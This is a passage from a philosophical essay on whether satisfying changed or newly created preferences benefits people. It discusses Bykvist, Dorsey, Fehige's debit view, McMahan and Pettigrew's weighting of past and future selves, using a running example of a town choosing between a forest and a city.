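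The rows now represent the times at which the man holds his attitudes, and the columns represent the periods those attitudes are about. Bykvist supposes that the young man rates his youth at 4 and his old age at 1, while the old man rates his youth at 1 and his old age at 2. Bykvist again looks at the diagonal. Both periods are good for the man, and his youth is better, by 4 to 2.

One argument for judging each future by the preferences of the people in it is that a period of someone's life can't be good for her at the time if it doesn't appeal to her then. Another is that a person may be unable to form any view of some other stage of her life. A young child can't grasp adulthood, and an old man may have forgotten his childhood. The diagonal needs only each stage's view of itself, so it allows a comparison even when the other cells are blank. The same would hold for one of Paul's transformative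 experiences.

But Bykvist no longer thinks the diagonal is all that matters. He describes a child who grows up in adversity, longs for a fulfilling life and later gets one. The longing doesn't make her childhood any less bad, but finally getting what she always wanted should surely matter. In another case, an author finishes her great work and falls into a coma just before it is published. Bykvist thinks its publication makes her life better even though she never learns of it.

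He solves this by separating how well someone is doing at a time from how well her life goes as a whole. Only her present attitude to her present life affects how well she is doing at the time. Her attitudes to other times can make her life better as a whole without improving any particular part of it. He leaves open how much weight these attitudes should get, but suggests it may depend on how long she held them, where they came from, how closely connected she is to her later self, and whether what she wanted was worth wanting.

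This is a large concession. On the simple diagonal view, a resident's love of the forest stops mattering once she has learned to love the city. But if attitudes about other times count towards how well a whole life goes, losing the forest she spent thirty years hoping to save may make her life worse as a whole, even if she now enjoys every day of it.

### "Better for" and "better off"

Moreno (2025) argues in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?* that the diagonal answers neither of the questions people ask about the periods of a life. In the paper's first example, a woman receives two gifts when she is young, a watch and a ring, and keeps them all her life. She rates the watch at 10 and the ring at −5 when she is young, and the watch at −3 and the ring at 7 when she is old.

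To measure how well her possessions suit her when she is young, we add up the row for her youth, 10 minus 5, and get 5. The row for her old age gives 4. To measure how good the watch is for her over her whole life, we add up its column and get 7. The ring's column gives 2. Both are reasonable things to measure, and neither calculation uses only the 10 and the 7 on the diagonal.

Moreno thinks the same is true of periods of life. How well off someone is at a time depends on all the attitudes she holds then, including those about other times, while how good a period is for her depends on all the attitudes she ever has towards it. Someone who wants to comfort a friend when the friend is worst off needs the first measure, and someone deciding whether to add another period to a life needs the second. Both measures add up to the same total over the whole life.

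Bykvist had already objected to both kinds of sum. Suppose a person is unhappy now and rates her present at −2 and her future at 2. Later she is happy, and rates her past at −4 and her present at 4. The ratings she gives at each time add up to zero, so by that measure she is no better off later, yet her life has plainly improved. Moreno replies that the later period is still better for her, since her two ratings of it add up to 6 and her two ratings of the earlier period add up to −6. Moreno attributes the feeling that she must also be better off to a confusion between two kinds of attitude.

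A young woman who loves grapes may know that she will dislike them when she is old. If asked about having grapes in old age, she may say she is in favour, but she probably means only that she would enjoy some now. She doesn't care whether she eats grapes when she is old. Her attitude is merely counterfactual, and it doesn't conflict with her later one. When the attitudes are like this, each self is happy for the other's preferences to decide what happens in the other's time, and the diagonal gives the right answer. But if the young woman does care what will happen later, Moreno sees no good reason to ignore that concern when asking how well off she is now.

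The explanation works well for grapes but less well for the woman whose life improved. Moreno imagines her saying in old age that the knowledge of her past struggles left her life only just worth living. A person could feel that way, but most people who had escaped a miserable youth and now loved their lives would say they were much better off, however strongly they wished the past had gone differently. They would be judging real feelings about real events.

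Still, the distinction helps with the town. The Sunday walker's dislike of the city is probably counterfactual, since she pictures herself there with her present tastes. Her neighbour actually minds that the old trees will be gone. If the council builds, there will be no future forest-dwellers to object, but the neighbour already exists and may want the forest until she dies, and the 8 and the 10 on the diagonal don't count that preference.

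### Changing people to fit the world

Suppose the council could instead cut down the trees, pave the ground for car parks and give everyone a harmless treatment that makes them love car parks. They would then rate their lives at 11. If the treatment leaves them clear-headed, the simple diagonal view ranks this future above both the forest and the city.

The main objection to this view is that if only the attitude people have while living a life counts, changing their wants to fit the world is as good as changing the world to fit their wants. Dorsey (2018), in *Preferences and Prudential Reasons*, raises the single-person version of this objection against preference theories in general. In his example, if satisfying preferences is what makes Faith's life good, she seems to have no prudential reason to refuse the pill that would make her content to stay a pilot.

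Dorsey rules out two easy replies. Faith's pill is certain to work, so one can't object that preferences are hard to change in practice and that a failed attempt may leave a person worse off. The pill could also change her idealised preferences, the ones she would have with full information and clear reasoning, so appealing to those doesn't help either.

Dorsey's own reply is that being an astronaut is good for Faith, and that it is good because she wants it. If the good were instead the combination of wanting something and having it, the pill and the space programme would each provide it. He distinguishes her welfare score, which is how well off she would be, from her prudential ordering, which is a ranked list of the things that would benefit her. Her score may be the same whether she takes the pill or joins the space programme. But her reasons come from the list, and of the two careers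 only being an astronaut is on it. The pill would change the list without getting her anything already on it.

So he calls taking the pill "aprudent", meaning that self-interest gives her no reason for or against it. She is imprudent in failing to become an astronaut. The treatment in the town would be similar, since it would give the residents nothing they want and only make them want what they already had.

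*Hidden Desires* (Yu 2022) objects that people sometimes do have a prudential reason to change what they want. A man who has never tried Burmese food prefers Japanese, but he would love Burmese food if he tried it. A woman with no musical talent wants to be a violinist and faces years of poverty and low self-esteem, though she would be happy as an engineer. Another man badly wants to be taller and can do nothing about it. Yu thinks each of them has a reason to acquire the preference that would serve them better.

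The first two cases are weaker than they look. The diner presumably already wants to enjoy his dinner, and the would-be violinist already wants to pay her rent and think well of herself. On Dorsey's view too, those wants can give them reasons to change their preferences. The case of the man who wants to be taller is harder to explain this way, particularly if he would rather be tall than be content with his height.

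In a note, Dorsey discusses a similar case, in which a person with an unattainable whim could take a pill and want something attainable instead. He suggests that welfare scores might generate some weak reasons after all. That would deal with whims, but it weakens his reply to the objection, because a large enough increase in someone's score from taking a pill could then outweigh what she now wants. He prefers to say that a preference a person would happily swap for another doesn't represent her values. But the man who minds his height may care about it a great deal.

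Heathwood has a better counterexample. Steven is severely depressed and lives in Fargo, North Dakota, where he will spend the rest of his life. Either of two drugs would cure him, but one would also make him prefer cold weather, and the other would make him prefer warm weather. He doesn't now care what the weather is like, or whether he will later live in a climate he likes. He should obviously take the drug that will make him prefer the cold. Yet he would have that preference only if he took that drug, so on Dorsey's principle it can't count in favour of taking it.

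Dorsey allows that a person's future ordering may in some cases be indeterminate, and that her prudential obligations are then indeterminate too. If that is his answer about Steven, it is hard to accept, because the right choice is so clear. His reply would also give little guidance wherever people's tastes are still unformed. In the town, Dorsey's principle excludes both the unborn forest-dwellers' love of the forest and the city-dwellers' love of the city, so the decision depends only on the preferences of people who already exist.

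Yu has another explanation of why Faith should refuse the pill, one that doesn't separate her reasons from her welfare. Faith probably has desires that the story leaves out, such as a desire to keep the ambitions that make her who she is, or a desire not to have her mind changed artificially. Suppose her desire to be an astronaut has a strength of 5, and her hidden desire to keep that ambition has a strength of 3. Becoming an astronaut satisfies both, for a total of 8, while taking the pill satisfies a new desire of strength 5 but frustrates the hidden one, for a total of 2.

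A critic could suppose that the pill also makes Faith want, with a strength of 3, to have lost her old ambition. Her total with the pill would then rise to 5, which is still less than 8. The two options would be equal only if the new desire had a strength of 6. Yu accepts that prudence would then be neutral, but suggests that self-respect might still give Faith a reason to refuse.

Someone who holds the simple diagonal view can't use this defence, because once Faith has taken the pill she no longer has the hidden desire, and the 3 points for its frustration no longer count. Heathwood accepts this sort of result and thinks changing one's desires is just as good as changing the world. Bykvist's later view is more open to the defence, since Faith's old wish not to be altered could count towards her life as a whole. In the same way, the residents' wish to be left as they are could make the car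 park the worse option, unless the treatment also made them glad enough to have had it.

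## Whether creating a preference and satisfying it does any good

On the diagonal view, the city scores 10 because the people living there would love it. But nobody loves it yet, so the council would have to create that preference as well as build the city. If giving people a new want and then satisfying it does them no good, the score of 10 is much too high.

### The rainforest, or getting what we want

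Suppose we want a rainforest to survive for its own sake, and it does. Anyone who bases value on preferences has to decide whether the good thing is the rainforest's survival or our getting what we wanted. Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996) debate this question in *Value Based on Preferences*. Österberg thinks the good thing is the satisfaction of the preference, which consists of wanting something and getting it. Rabinowicz thinks it is the object of the preference, in this case the rainforest's survival.

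On Österberg's satisfaction version, every new satisfied want adds something good, so wants that are easy to satisfy seem worth producing. On Rabinowicz's object version, a rainforest's survival, for example, is valuable because we want it to survive, but satisfying that want is not a further goal.

In a shorter Swedish paper, *Värde grundat på preferens*, Rabinowicz (1996) argues that his version fits the way people want things. Someone who wants to understand relativity out of curiosity wants the understanding itself, and may not care about having one more satisfied preference. Rabinowicz also adapts an argument from the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler. If people accepted the satisfaction version and wanted only to have their preferences satisfied, they would have no other preferences left to satisfy. The satisfaction version therefore depends on people continuing to want things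 that, according to that version, have no value.

Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, adds that the satisfaction version depends less on people's own attitudes than it seems to. It implies that wanting something and getting it is good for a person even if she doesn't care about having the two together, which makes it look like an objective list theory with satisfied desire as the only good on the list.

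But choosing the object version doesn't settle whether new wants add anything. Van Weelden accepts that the two versions may have the same implications for how well off everyone is, since a new want can make a new thing good for someone. Bykvist says his own theory could take either form. Rabinowicz's version has different implications because he lets only the preferences people have in the actual world determine what is valuable. If we want the rainforest to survive even in a world where nobody would care about it, its survival there is valuable, although it satisfies nobody in that world.

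McNaughton and Garrard (1996) object that Rabinowicz's version isn't utilitarianism, because utilitarians care about how well lives go, and on this version even a world without sentient beings could be valuable. They are right, but a councillor who thinks old forests matter for their own sake won't mind if her view isn't utilitarian. The word "actual" is a problem for her, as it was for the present-standard view, because if the council builds the city, the city-dwellers' preferences will be actual too.

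### From headaches to a moral ledger

Bykvist also uses his headache example to show that creating a preference and satisfying it sometimes does no good. If he benefited every time one of his preferences was satisfied, he could improve his life by forming more preferences not to have a headache and then not having one. Since he is neutral about the absence of a headache, he concludes that a positive good requires getting something one favours.

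This correction works for wants that are really aversions, and probably also for a case of Parfit's. He offers to inject someone with an addictive drug. She would wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose. The dose would give her no pleasure, but it would keep the desire from becoming painful, and she would always have enough of the drug. She would satisfy a strong desire every day, yet few people would think Parfit had improved her life.

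Bykvist's correction doesn't cover an example from the philosopher Christoph Fehige. We paint the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her want it to be red. Even if Kate now wholeheartedly favours the red tree, it is hard to see how we have benefited her.

Fehige holds that frustrating a preference is bad but satisfying one is never good in itself, a view he calls anti-frustrationism. Peter Singer defended much the same idea as the debit view. McMahan reports in *Are animals* (2025) that Singer compared creating an unsatisfied preference to entering a debit in a moral ledger, which is cancelled when the preference is satisfied. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because we have plenty of water. Singer thinks we welcome a new desire only if it helps us achieve something we already want.

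Singer needed the debit view to answer a challenge from the legal philosopher Herbert Hart. Singer had argued that killing a person is normally wrong because it frustrates her preference to go on living, though other people's preferences could in principle outweigh hers. Hart asked why newly created preferences couldn't outweigh hers too. If they could, it might be permissible to kill someone painlessly and create another person who was equally keen to live. On the debit view, satisfying the new person's preferences only cancels the debit from creating them, so it can't make up for the killing.

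### Ten wants or one

Suppose people in one future have ten equally strong wants and satisfy nine of them. In another future, they have one want of the same strength and satisfy it.

| Future | Satisfied wants | Frustrated wants | Net satisfaction | Frustrations alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten wants | 9 | 1 | 8 | −1 |
| One want | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first future has the higher net satisfaction, 8 to 1. On the debit view, which counts only frustrations, the second future is better, 0 to −1. If we gave the people in the first future a hundred more wants like Kate's and satisfied them all, their net satisfaction would rise to 108, but their score on the debit view would stay at −1.

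Both methods favour removing a want that can't be met. If people in the first future lost only their frustrated want, their net satisfaction would rise from 8 to 9 and their score on the debit view from −1 to 0. Sometimes this seems right. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, argues that the right aim is sometimes to change people's preferences to fit the facts, rather than the facts to fit their preferences. The man who badly wants to be taller might be an example.

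The methods disagree when satisfied wants would disappear along with the frustrated one. A drug that left people indifferent to everything would remove all ten wants, nine of them satisfied. They would lose 8 by the net measure but gain 1 on the debit view.

In the town, the debit view favours keeping the forest. The city-dwellers' love of their streets would add nothing, while building would frustrate the residents who want the forest to stand. For the same reason, the council would gain nothing by treating everyone to make them love car parks.

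But on the debit view, the treatment need not count as a loss either. Suppose it removed the residents' love of the forest before anyone felled a tree. If preferences stop counting once people no longer hold them, nobody would have a frustrated preference, and the car parks and the forest would both score zero. The debit view removes one motive for manipulating people, the hope of creating extra satisfaction, but by itself it doesn't protect what they already care about.

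### Replacing old attachments

Arneson's pill raises the same problem within one life. Suppose his love for Sam and his other attachments have a combined strength of 50. Without the pill, he satisfies them all and scores 50. With it, he frustrates them but satisfies new desires with a combined strength of 120, so his net score is 70. Enough new satisfactions could outweigh his old attachments, however strong they were. His marriage would be replaceable, much as Hart thought a person would be, because it would matter only as a source of satisfaction.

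In 1989 the philosopher Brian Barry suggested an alternative, modelled on a view about population. Some people favour making people happy but are neutral about creating happy people. Similarly, someone could favour satisfying people's desires but be neutral about creating desires that will be satisfied.

To protect Arneson's attachments, such a view has to count the frustration of his old desires against the pill, even though he will no longer have them, and it can't treat the satisfaction of his new desires as compensation. The pill then scores −50, since the 120 doesn't count.

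It is hard to decide which desires to protect. If only desires that people have now count, a young man who doesn't care about his old age has no reason to save for it. A better version counts every desire that will exist whatever he chooses, which is close to Dorsey's principle. But like that principle, it gives the wrong answer about Heathwood's example of Steven in Fargo, whose taste for cold or warm weather will depend on which drug he takes.

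Steven's case suggests combining Barry's idea with the debit view. Desires that will exist anyway would count in full, and others would count only if they were frustrated. Steven should then reject the drug that makes him like warm weather and take the other one, because only the first would leave him with a frustrated preference. Arneson should still refuse the pill, because his new satisfactions couldn't make up for what he would lose. The combined view seems to be the best way to protect existing preferences.

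The view may protect old attachments too well, since people often do better by letting them go. Someone who loved an unsuitable man at nineteen may be right to move on. A defender can reply that she already wanted a happy life, or was already disposed to love somebody kinder, so the new attachment serves preferences she had before. This reply often works, but not for someone who will come to care about something entirely new.

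A compromise would let new satisfactions replace old attachments only when the gain exceeded some threshold. Arneson could then refuse a pill that offered a gain of 20 but might have to accept one that offered 2,000. People who think he owes it to Sam to refuse however large the gain will object, but the compromise avoids treating every existing attachment as one that can never be replaced.

### Every preference came from somewhere

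A simple argument challenges all these views. Suppose a woman spends an evening with someone she loves in a room that smells of roses, and is fond of the smell from then on. A friend who later brings her roses does her some good. Every preference was once new, so if the newness of her fondness had kept the roses from doing her good, nobody could ever help anyone by giving them what they want.

Suppose that causing her fondness for roses did neither good nor bad. The friend could then have caused it himself and still have done good by bringing the roses. It shouldn't matter whether one person or two perform these acts, or whether they happen a year apart or at the same time. So creating a preference and satisfying it does good.

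One could reject this conclusion by saying that creating a preference is bad enough to cancel the good of satisfying it. But parents create a lifetime of preferences whenever they have a child, so having children would then generally be bad, and the world would be better without many happy people. That is harder to believe than that the woman gained something by coming to love roses.

A defender of the debit view can question what "does good" means here. Since the woman loves roses, she is better off with them than without them, but it doesn't follow that she is better off than if she had never cared about roses. Similarly, keeping a promise is better than breaking it, but promising to hop on one leg and then hopping doesn't improve the world.

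On the debit view, the woman scores 0 if she never has the preference for roses, 0 if she has it and gets roses, and −1 if she has it and gets none. Once she has the preference, her friend does good by giving her roses, which raises her score from −1 to 0. But creating the preference is neutral only if someone will satisfy it, so we can't count its creation as neutral and then count its satisfaction as an added good.

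The argument therefore doesn't refute the debit view. It works better against someone who thinks satisfied preferences are positively good but wants to exclude those that somebody deliberately created. Once the woman loves roses, she benefits from getting them whether her fondness arose by chance or a florist arranged it.

### Creating happy people

The implication about parents is still a serious problem. Suppose a child will have a thousand equally strong wants and satisfy 999 of them. On the debit view her life scores −1, below the 0 for never existing. Even if she satisfied every want, her life would be no better than never existing. Fehige accepts this, but most people would take it as a reason to reject his view.

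Singer tried to avoid it by adding values that don't depend on preferences, such as pleasure, and perhaps love, friendship and knowledge. A child's happiness could then justify having her even though she won't get everything she wants.

McMahan argues that this brings back Hart's challenge. If the happiness in a new life can outweigh the frustrated preferences in it, the happiness in enough new lives can outweigh one existing person's frustrated preference to go on living. People would again be replaceable, though it might take several new people to replace one. Singer could reply that no amount of happiness can outweigh a frustrated preference. But then a child's happiness could never outweigh even one frustrated preference, and it would be wrong to have children.

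This is a strong objection to the way Singer uses the debit view, but it doesn't refute the view itself. McMahan doesn't think any acceptable form of utilitarianism can rule out replacing people, and he relies partly on moral constraints against killing. A defender of the debit view could adopt the same constraints. She could let happiness outweigh frustration when people decide whether to have a child, while still denying that satisfied preferences add value.

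McMahan also thinks thirst is a misleading example. He uses Bernard Williams's distinction between conditional desires, which matter only if a person is going to stay alive, and categorical desires, which give her a reason to stay alive. Thirst is usually conditional, though McMahan says that drinking when very thirsty can be an intense pleasure. A wish to finish a novel may be categorical. Babies have no categorical desires but develop them as they grow up. If satisfying these desires only cancelled a debit, nothing in anyone's life could be positively good as far as preferences are concerned.

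He adds that people need new categorical desires for their lives to stay good, because they keep satisfying the ones they have. Striving also matters, and McMahan quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that being without some of the things one wants is an indispensable part of happiness.

Singer might say that new desires are welcome because people already want to go on having good lives. McMahan replies that this tacitly assumes a different account of a good life. On the debit view, he argues, a good life could consist only in satisfying desires a person already has, so wanting a good life would give her no reason to acquire new ones.

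A defender who follows Singer in valuing pleasure and friendship has a better answer. A new passion for choral singing brings company, absorption and delight, which the defender can count as benefits separate from the satisfaction of the preference. Kate's wish for a red tree need not bring any of these, and satisfying it seems not to benefit her. But her wish is also trivial and unconnected with the rest of her life, so McMahan could say that satisfying a desire of that kind never makes a life better. We can't tell from the example which explanation is right.

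McMahan suggests how Singer could have kept his pluralism without the debit view. Satisfying a preference would be positively good, but only preferences that exist whatever we choose would give us preference-based reasons. There would also be weaker, impersonal reasons to create happiness, and these would explain why it is wrong to create someone who will be miserable. In the town, the residents' wish to keep the forest would have priority. The city-dwellers' love of the city, even though satisfied, would give the council no preference-based reason to build it. But their happiness would still count, and it could outweigh the residents' wish if the city made enough people happy.

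## Weighing present and future preferences together

If the city-dwellers' happiness can outweigh the residents' wish to keep the forest, the council needs to know how much weight to give each. This question doesn't arise on the present-standard view or the diagonal view, because each counts only one group's attitude to each future. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew counts both present and future preferences. He had spent years unable to decide whether to adopt a child, partly because he thought becoming a parent might change what he valued.

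### A person as a group of selves

Pettigrew treats a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. Her present self has the power to decide, but decides for all of them. Pettigrew (2023), in *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves*, compares the present self to the head of a university department, a job that each member takes in turn. The head may give her own projects some extra weight, but she also has duties to the other members.

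He starts from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice. A utility is a number for how much someone values an outcome. The theory tells her to choose the option with the highest average utility, counting each possible outcome in proportion to how likely she thinks it is. Pettigrew keeps this rule but replaces her present utilities with a weighted average of the utilities of her different selves:

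V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × Σᵢ α(s, i) × U(s, i)

Here a is an option and s is one way things might turn out, including how her values would develop. P(s | a) is how likely she now thinks s would be if she chose a. U(s, i) is how much her self at time i in s values that outcome, and α(s, i) is the weight given to that self. The weights for each outcome add up to 1, and she should choose the option with the highest V.

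Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who can join the police or become a conservation officer. With her present values, she rates police work at 3 and conservation at 5. But police work would probably make her value conformity more, and she would then rate the job at 10. Conservation would leave her values as they are. If she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of α and her future self a weight of 1 − α, the police job scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation scores 5. She should join the police if α is less than 5/7.

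As a police officer, Aneri would rate conservation at only 1. That rating doesn't count, because only the selves who exist in an outcome help to judge it, and if she goes into conservation she will never have a police officer's values.

The answer also depends on how much she would like the job. If she would come to rate police work at 5.5, she should join only if she gives her present self less than a fifth of the weight.

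### Why he averages utilities

Aneri could combine her selves' rankings of the careers, much as an election combines voters' rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of doing this can satisfy three seemingly modest conditions at once. Pettigrew thinks one of these conditions is implausible, so his main objection is that rankings leave out how strongly each self prefers one option to another.

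Suppose three selves rate option A at 10, 4 and 7, and option B at 1, 5 and 3. A has the higher average, 7 to 3. Another three selves rate A at 5, 1 and 6, and B at 4, 10 and 4, so B has the higher average, 6 to 4. In both groups, the first and third selves prefer A and the second prefers B, so a method that uses only rankings has to give both groups the same answer.

He also argues for weighted averages over other ways of combining numbers. A compromise shouldn't be further from the members' attitudes than it needs to be, so we should reject it if another compromise is closer to every member. If we measure distance in the ordinary geometrical way, this rules out every compromise except the weighted averages. But the argument doesn't favour any particular weights. It even allows giving one self all the weight, since the result is still a weighted average.

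Pettigrew uses the present self's beliefs instead of averaging the beliefs of all the selves. All the selves want their beliefs to be true, so none of them can complain if the present self relies on her own best estimate of the facts, though they could complain if she relied only on her own values.

Matthias Hild discovered an awkward consequence of averaging utilities, which is that the recommended choice can depend on whether people average their expected utilities or their utilities for each possible outcome. Pettigrew illustrates this with two friends, Maura and Noni, who are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington* or stay at home. Both rate staying at home at 0. Maura would rate a biography of the president at 3 and a political drama at −5, and Noni would rate them the other way round. Each is 75% confident that it's the kind of film she would like, so each expects a utility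 of 1 from going. If they average those expected utilities, they should go. But if they first average their utilities for each kind of film, both kinds get −1, so they should stay at home.

He replies that the chooser should describe the outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of her selves will ever care about. This gives a definite answer, but it would be hard for the town council to apply, because the council would have to describe the city in terms of things that nobody in the town yet cares about.

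### Putting two selves on one scale

Like the diagonal view, Pettigrew's average needs to measure different selves' preferences on a common scale, with the same zero point and unit. He thinks strength of desire is a real feature of people's minds, which shows in how disappointed they are when they don't get something and in what they will risk to get it.

Pettigrew rejects several ways of putting different selves' utilities on a common scale. One is to give everyone's worst outcome a 0 and best outcome a 1. But then a man could raise his utility for lemon ice cream just by thinking of a torture worse than any he had considered before. John Harsanyi proposed that we imagine being each person in each outcome and ask which we would prefer. Pettigrew doubts that people can do this accurately for the selves who differ most from them, and those are the selves that make the choice hard.

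We also cannot find an outcome that Aneri values equally before and after she joins the police. Each complete outcome includes her career, and her attitude to that has changed, so she now values every complete outcome differently. This is true even if she says she likes chocolate ice cream as much as she used to.

His own solution is to compare differences. Suppose Aneri now rates one version of police life at 3 and a slightly better version at 4. If she judges that her liking for the first version would grow by the present gap between the two, her future self would rate the first version at 4. Two such matches fix the zero point and the unit of her future scale.

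People do sometimes make such judgments. A father might say that he now prefers quiet evenings to parties by about as much as he used to prefer parties to quiet evenings. But he can remember both preferences, while Aneri has to predict one of hers before she chooses, and no future city-dweller will remember having been one of today's residents.

### How much weight the present needs

Suppose the council gives the people choosing now a weight of w and the people who will live in the result a weight of 1 − w. The forest gets 8 from each group, so it scores 8 whatever the weight. The city scores 2w + 10(1 − w), which equals 10 − 8w. The forest therefore scores higher only if w is more than 1/4.

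The city scores 2 on the present-standard view, where w is 1, and 10 on the diagonal view, where w is 0. People who accept Pettigrew's method can still disagree just as much, but they will be disagreeing about what w should be.

They may also disagree about the scale. If we halve the city-dwellers' ratings, the city scores 5 − 3w and the forest wins at every weight. If we double them, the city scores 20 − 18w and the forest wins only if w is more than 2/3. So the council can't choose a sensible weight without knowing how to compare the two groups' ratings.

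Giving each generation equal weight seems the obvious choice. The present generation would then get more than a quarter of the weight only if fewer than three generations came after it, so the council should build the city if it expects the town to last another hundred years or so.

### What the present owes to the past

Philosophers often give past preferences no weight at all. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for someone to decide what to do partly based on what he wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees, and argues from a case about two people. Roshni's grandmother gave up painting and country walks to teach her, and hoped she would go to university. The grandmother has died, and Roshni leans slightly against going. If her grandmother's wish led her to go anyway, few people would call that a mistake.

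He thinks the same can be true within one life. Blandine spent years practising music and studying hard so that she could support herself as a musician. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and now wants to study particle physics. She has a university place partly because her earlier selves stayed in while their friends went out. Pettigrew concludes that she should give her earlier selves' wishes some weight when a friend invites her to join a band.

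His principle is that a self who has justly benefited from earlier selves' sacrifices ought to give some weight to what those selves wanted. The duty is stronger if the sacrifice was large or the later self sought the benefit. A favour done to get something back is an investment and creates no such duty, which stops people from using gifts to secure obedience.

Robert Nozick objected to principles of this kind on the grounds that nobody can throw a book into your house and then demand payment for it. Pettigrew replies that a duty can exist even if nobody may enforce it. This answers the complaint about coercion, but a person might still wonder why an unrequested gift should give the giver a say in the recipient's career. Blandine, for example, could show her gratitude to her younger selves for the university place by studying hard.

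In the town, the principle would give some weight to the preferences of the dead if they had made sacrifices to save the forest from loggers, but not just because they liked trees.

### Nearer and more similar selves

Most people care more about next week than about a week thirty years from now. The risk of dying first explains only a little of this. If that risk were her only reason, a person who wanted one block of chocolate today as much as two blocks next week would have to think she had an even chance of dying within the week. Pettigrew relies instead on Parfit's idea that our connections with later selves weaken. He thinks we may give more weight to selves who share more of our memories, beliefs and values.

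Arif Ahmed objects that this lets people exploit us. Memories of the last few minutes fade quickly, while character traits last for years, so our concern would fall steeply at first and then level off. Preferences that follow this pattern can reverse as time passes. A woman might pay in the morning to exchange her ticket to one musical for a ticket to another, and then pay in the afternoon to swap back. She would end up with her original ticket and less money.

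Pettigrew accepts that this can happen but denies that it makes her irrational. To rule it out, she would have to keep the same weights all her life, and the only principled way to do that would be to weight all her selves equally. She would then have to make decisions for the sake of distant selves who hardly seem like her. This is a good reply for someone whose values have really changed, since she isn't confused when she pays to undo an earlier choice. A town that paid to fell its forest and then paid to replant it would find the reply less reassuring.

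Weighting by similarity has a worse consequence for the town. Future forest-dwellers would be much like today's residents, and city-dwellers would not. The council would therefore give the city-dwellers less weight, and because the weights add up to 1, the residents' rating of 2 would count for more. The city scores 7.6 and narrowly loses if the city-dwellers get a weight of 0.7, but it would score 8.4 and win if they got 0.8. So the city can lose just because its people would be unlike today's residents, and the original question was whether that difference should count against it.

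Burri's (2022) *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* raises a similar difficulty for individuals. Pettigrew's character Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but knows that when he retires he will prefer to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. If he gives more weight to his present self, he should make the commitment. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it would be at least as reasonable for Fernanda to give more weight to her later values, because they are morally better.

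Pettigrew's method also allows this, since it imposes few limits on the weights. Burri's main criticism is that the method therefore gives little practical guidance. Almost any decision about the pension would maximise the weighted average for some choice of weights. She still recommends the book, because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better. David Strohmaier (2021), reviewing the book in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, suggests that readers may want more than the three pages Pettigrew spends on preferences about which preferences to have.

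Burri is right that the method won't tell Fernanda what to do, but it does make her state how much her present wishes count. A reason that sounds decisive may look weaker once she sees that it requires giving those wishes a weight of 0.95.

### People who will never exist

Pettigrew's method scores the forest without counting the 3 that city-dwellers would give it. It might seem fairer to count every standpoint in the grid. The forest would then win easily, with 8 + 8 + 3 = 19 to the city's 2 + 1 + 10 = 13.

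But some of those ratings belong to people who will never exist. Bykvist objects that irrelevant options can then change the ranking, as they can in the town. Suppose an official suggests a fishing harbour, which only its own inhabitants would like. They would rate the forest at 1 and the city at 9, bringing the totals to 20 for the forest and 22 for the city. The city now wins, even though nobody has learned anything new about either place and the council doesn't intend to build the harbour.

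Anyone who could add options to the list could get the result they wanted by inventing people whose tastes favoured it. Pettigrew's method avoids this because the harbour people would help judge only the harbour.

### Dementia and living wills

Families and doctors caring for people with dementia often have to choose between a person's earlier and later preferences. A person may write a living will, which says how she wants others to treat her once she can no longer decide, and later seem to want something else.

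In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who enjoyed her days and seemed remarkably happy. He asked what doctors should do if, years before, she had refused in writing any life-saving treatment in that condition. He thought they should respect the refusal. Margo still had what he called experiential interests, such as the pleasure of eating a sandwich. But people also have critical interests, which concern whether their lives as a whole go as they think they should. Dworkin argued that Margo's earlier view of how her life should go still stood because she could no longer form a new one.

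Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, thought that carers should protect a contented patient's present interests, even against her earlier instructions. People who sign such documents often know little about what living with dementia will be like for them, and many never had the kind of plan for their whole lives that Dworkin describes.

Pettigrew is closer to Dresser. If a person is a series of selves, none of them is the real one whom the others might betray, so an earlier self needs some special claim to bind a later one, which it can gain through sacrifice. Suppose a man with dementia wants to leave his estate to a charity a carer mentioned, while his living will leaves it to his family. His earlier selves built up the estate, so their wishes may have a claim on him. Pettigrew finds it harder to see why the earlier selves of a lifelong vegetarian who now asks for meat should have a similar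 claim.

Before deferring to a patient's later self, carers need to know whether the patient's values have changed. In his book, Pettigrew imagines Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill probably still has his old values and is tempted to act against them. Brenda, by contrast, converts after spending days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, and is then fatally injured on her way home. If she asks for a priest, she is acting on her new values, so her carers may grant her request.

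Pettigrew also separates a patient's beliefs from her desires. Dementia can make it hard for her to understand what a choice will lead to, and carers can help with that. It doesn't follow that her desires are less legitimate. For twenty years he has helped run a club for adults with cognitive disabilities, and he says helpers there explain to members how to get what they want but don't tell them what to want.

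This is convincing about meals and music, but Margo's case is harder. She may enjoy every day and yet be unable to think about whether to go on living. If so, she has no present preference about treatment to weigh against her earlier refusal, which supports Dworkin. Dresser could reply that Margo's enjoyment is a reason to treat her whether or not she has a preference about it. But that reply relies on the value of enjoyment, which averaging preferences doesn't measure.

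Weighting every year equally wouldn't settle such cases sensibly either. Seventy years of earlier wishes would outweigh five years of later ones, and a person who fell ill young would have more say over her own care than someone who fell ill in old age.

### From one person to a town

Pettigrew's formula doesn't require the selves to belong to one person. He borrowed the approach from social choice theory, which studies how groups should combine their members' views. He also uses Roshni's duty to her grandmother to argue for Blandine's duty to her younger selves. So the method may seem easy to apply to a whole society.

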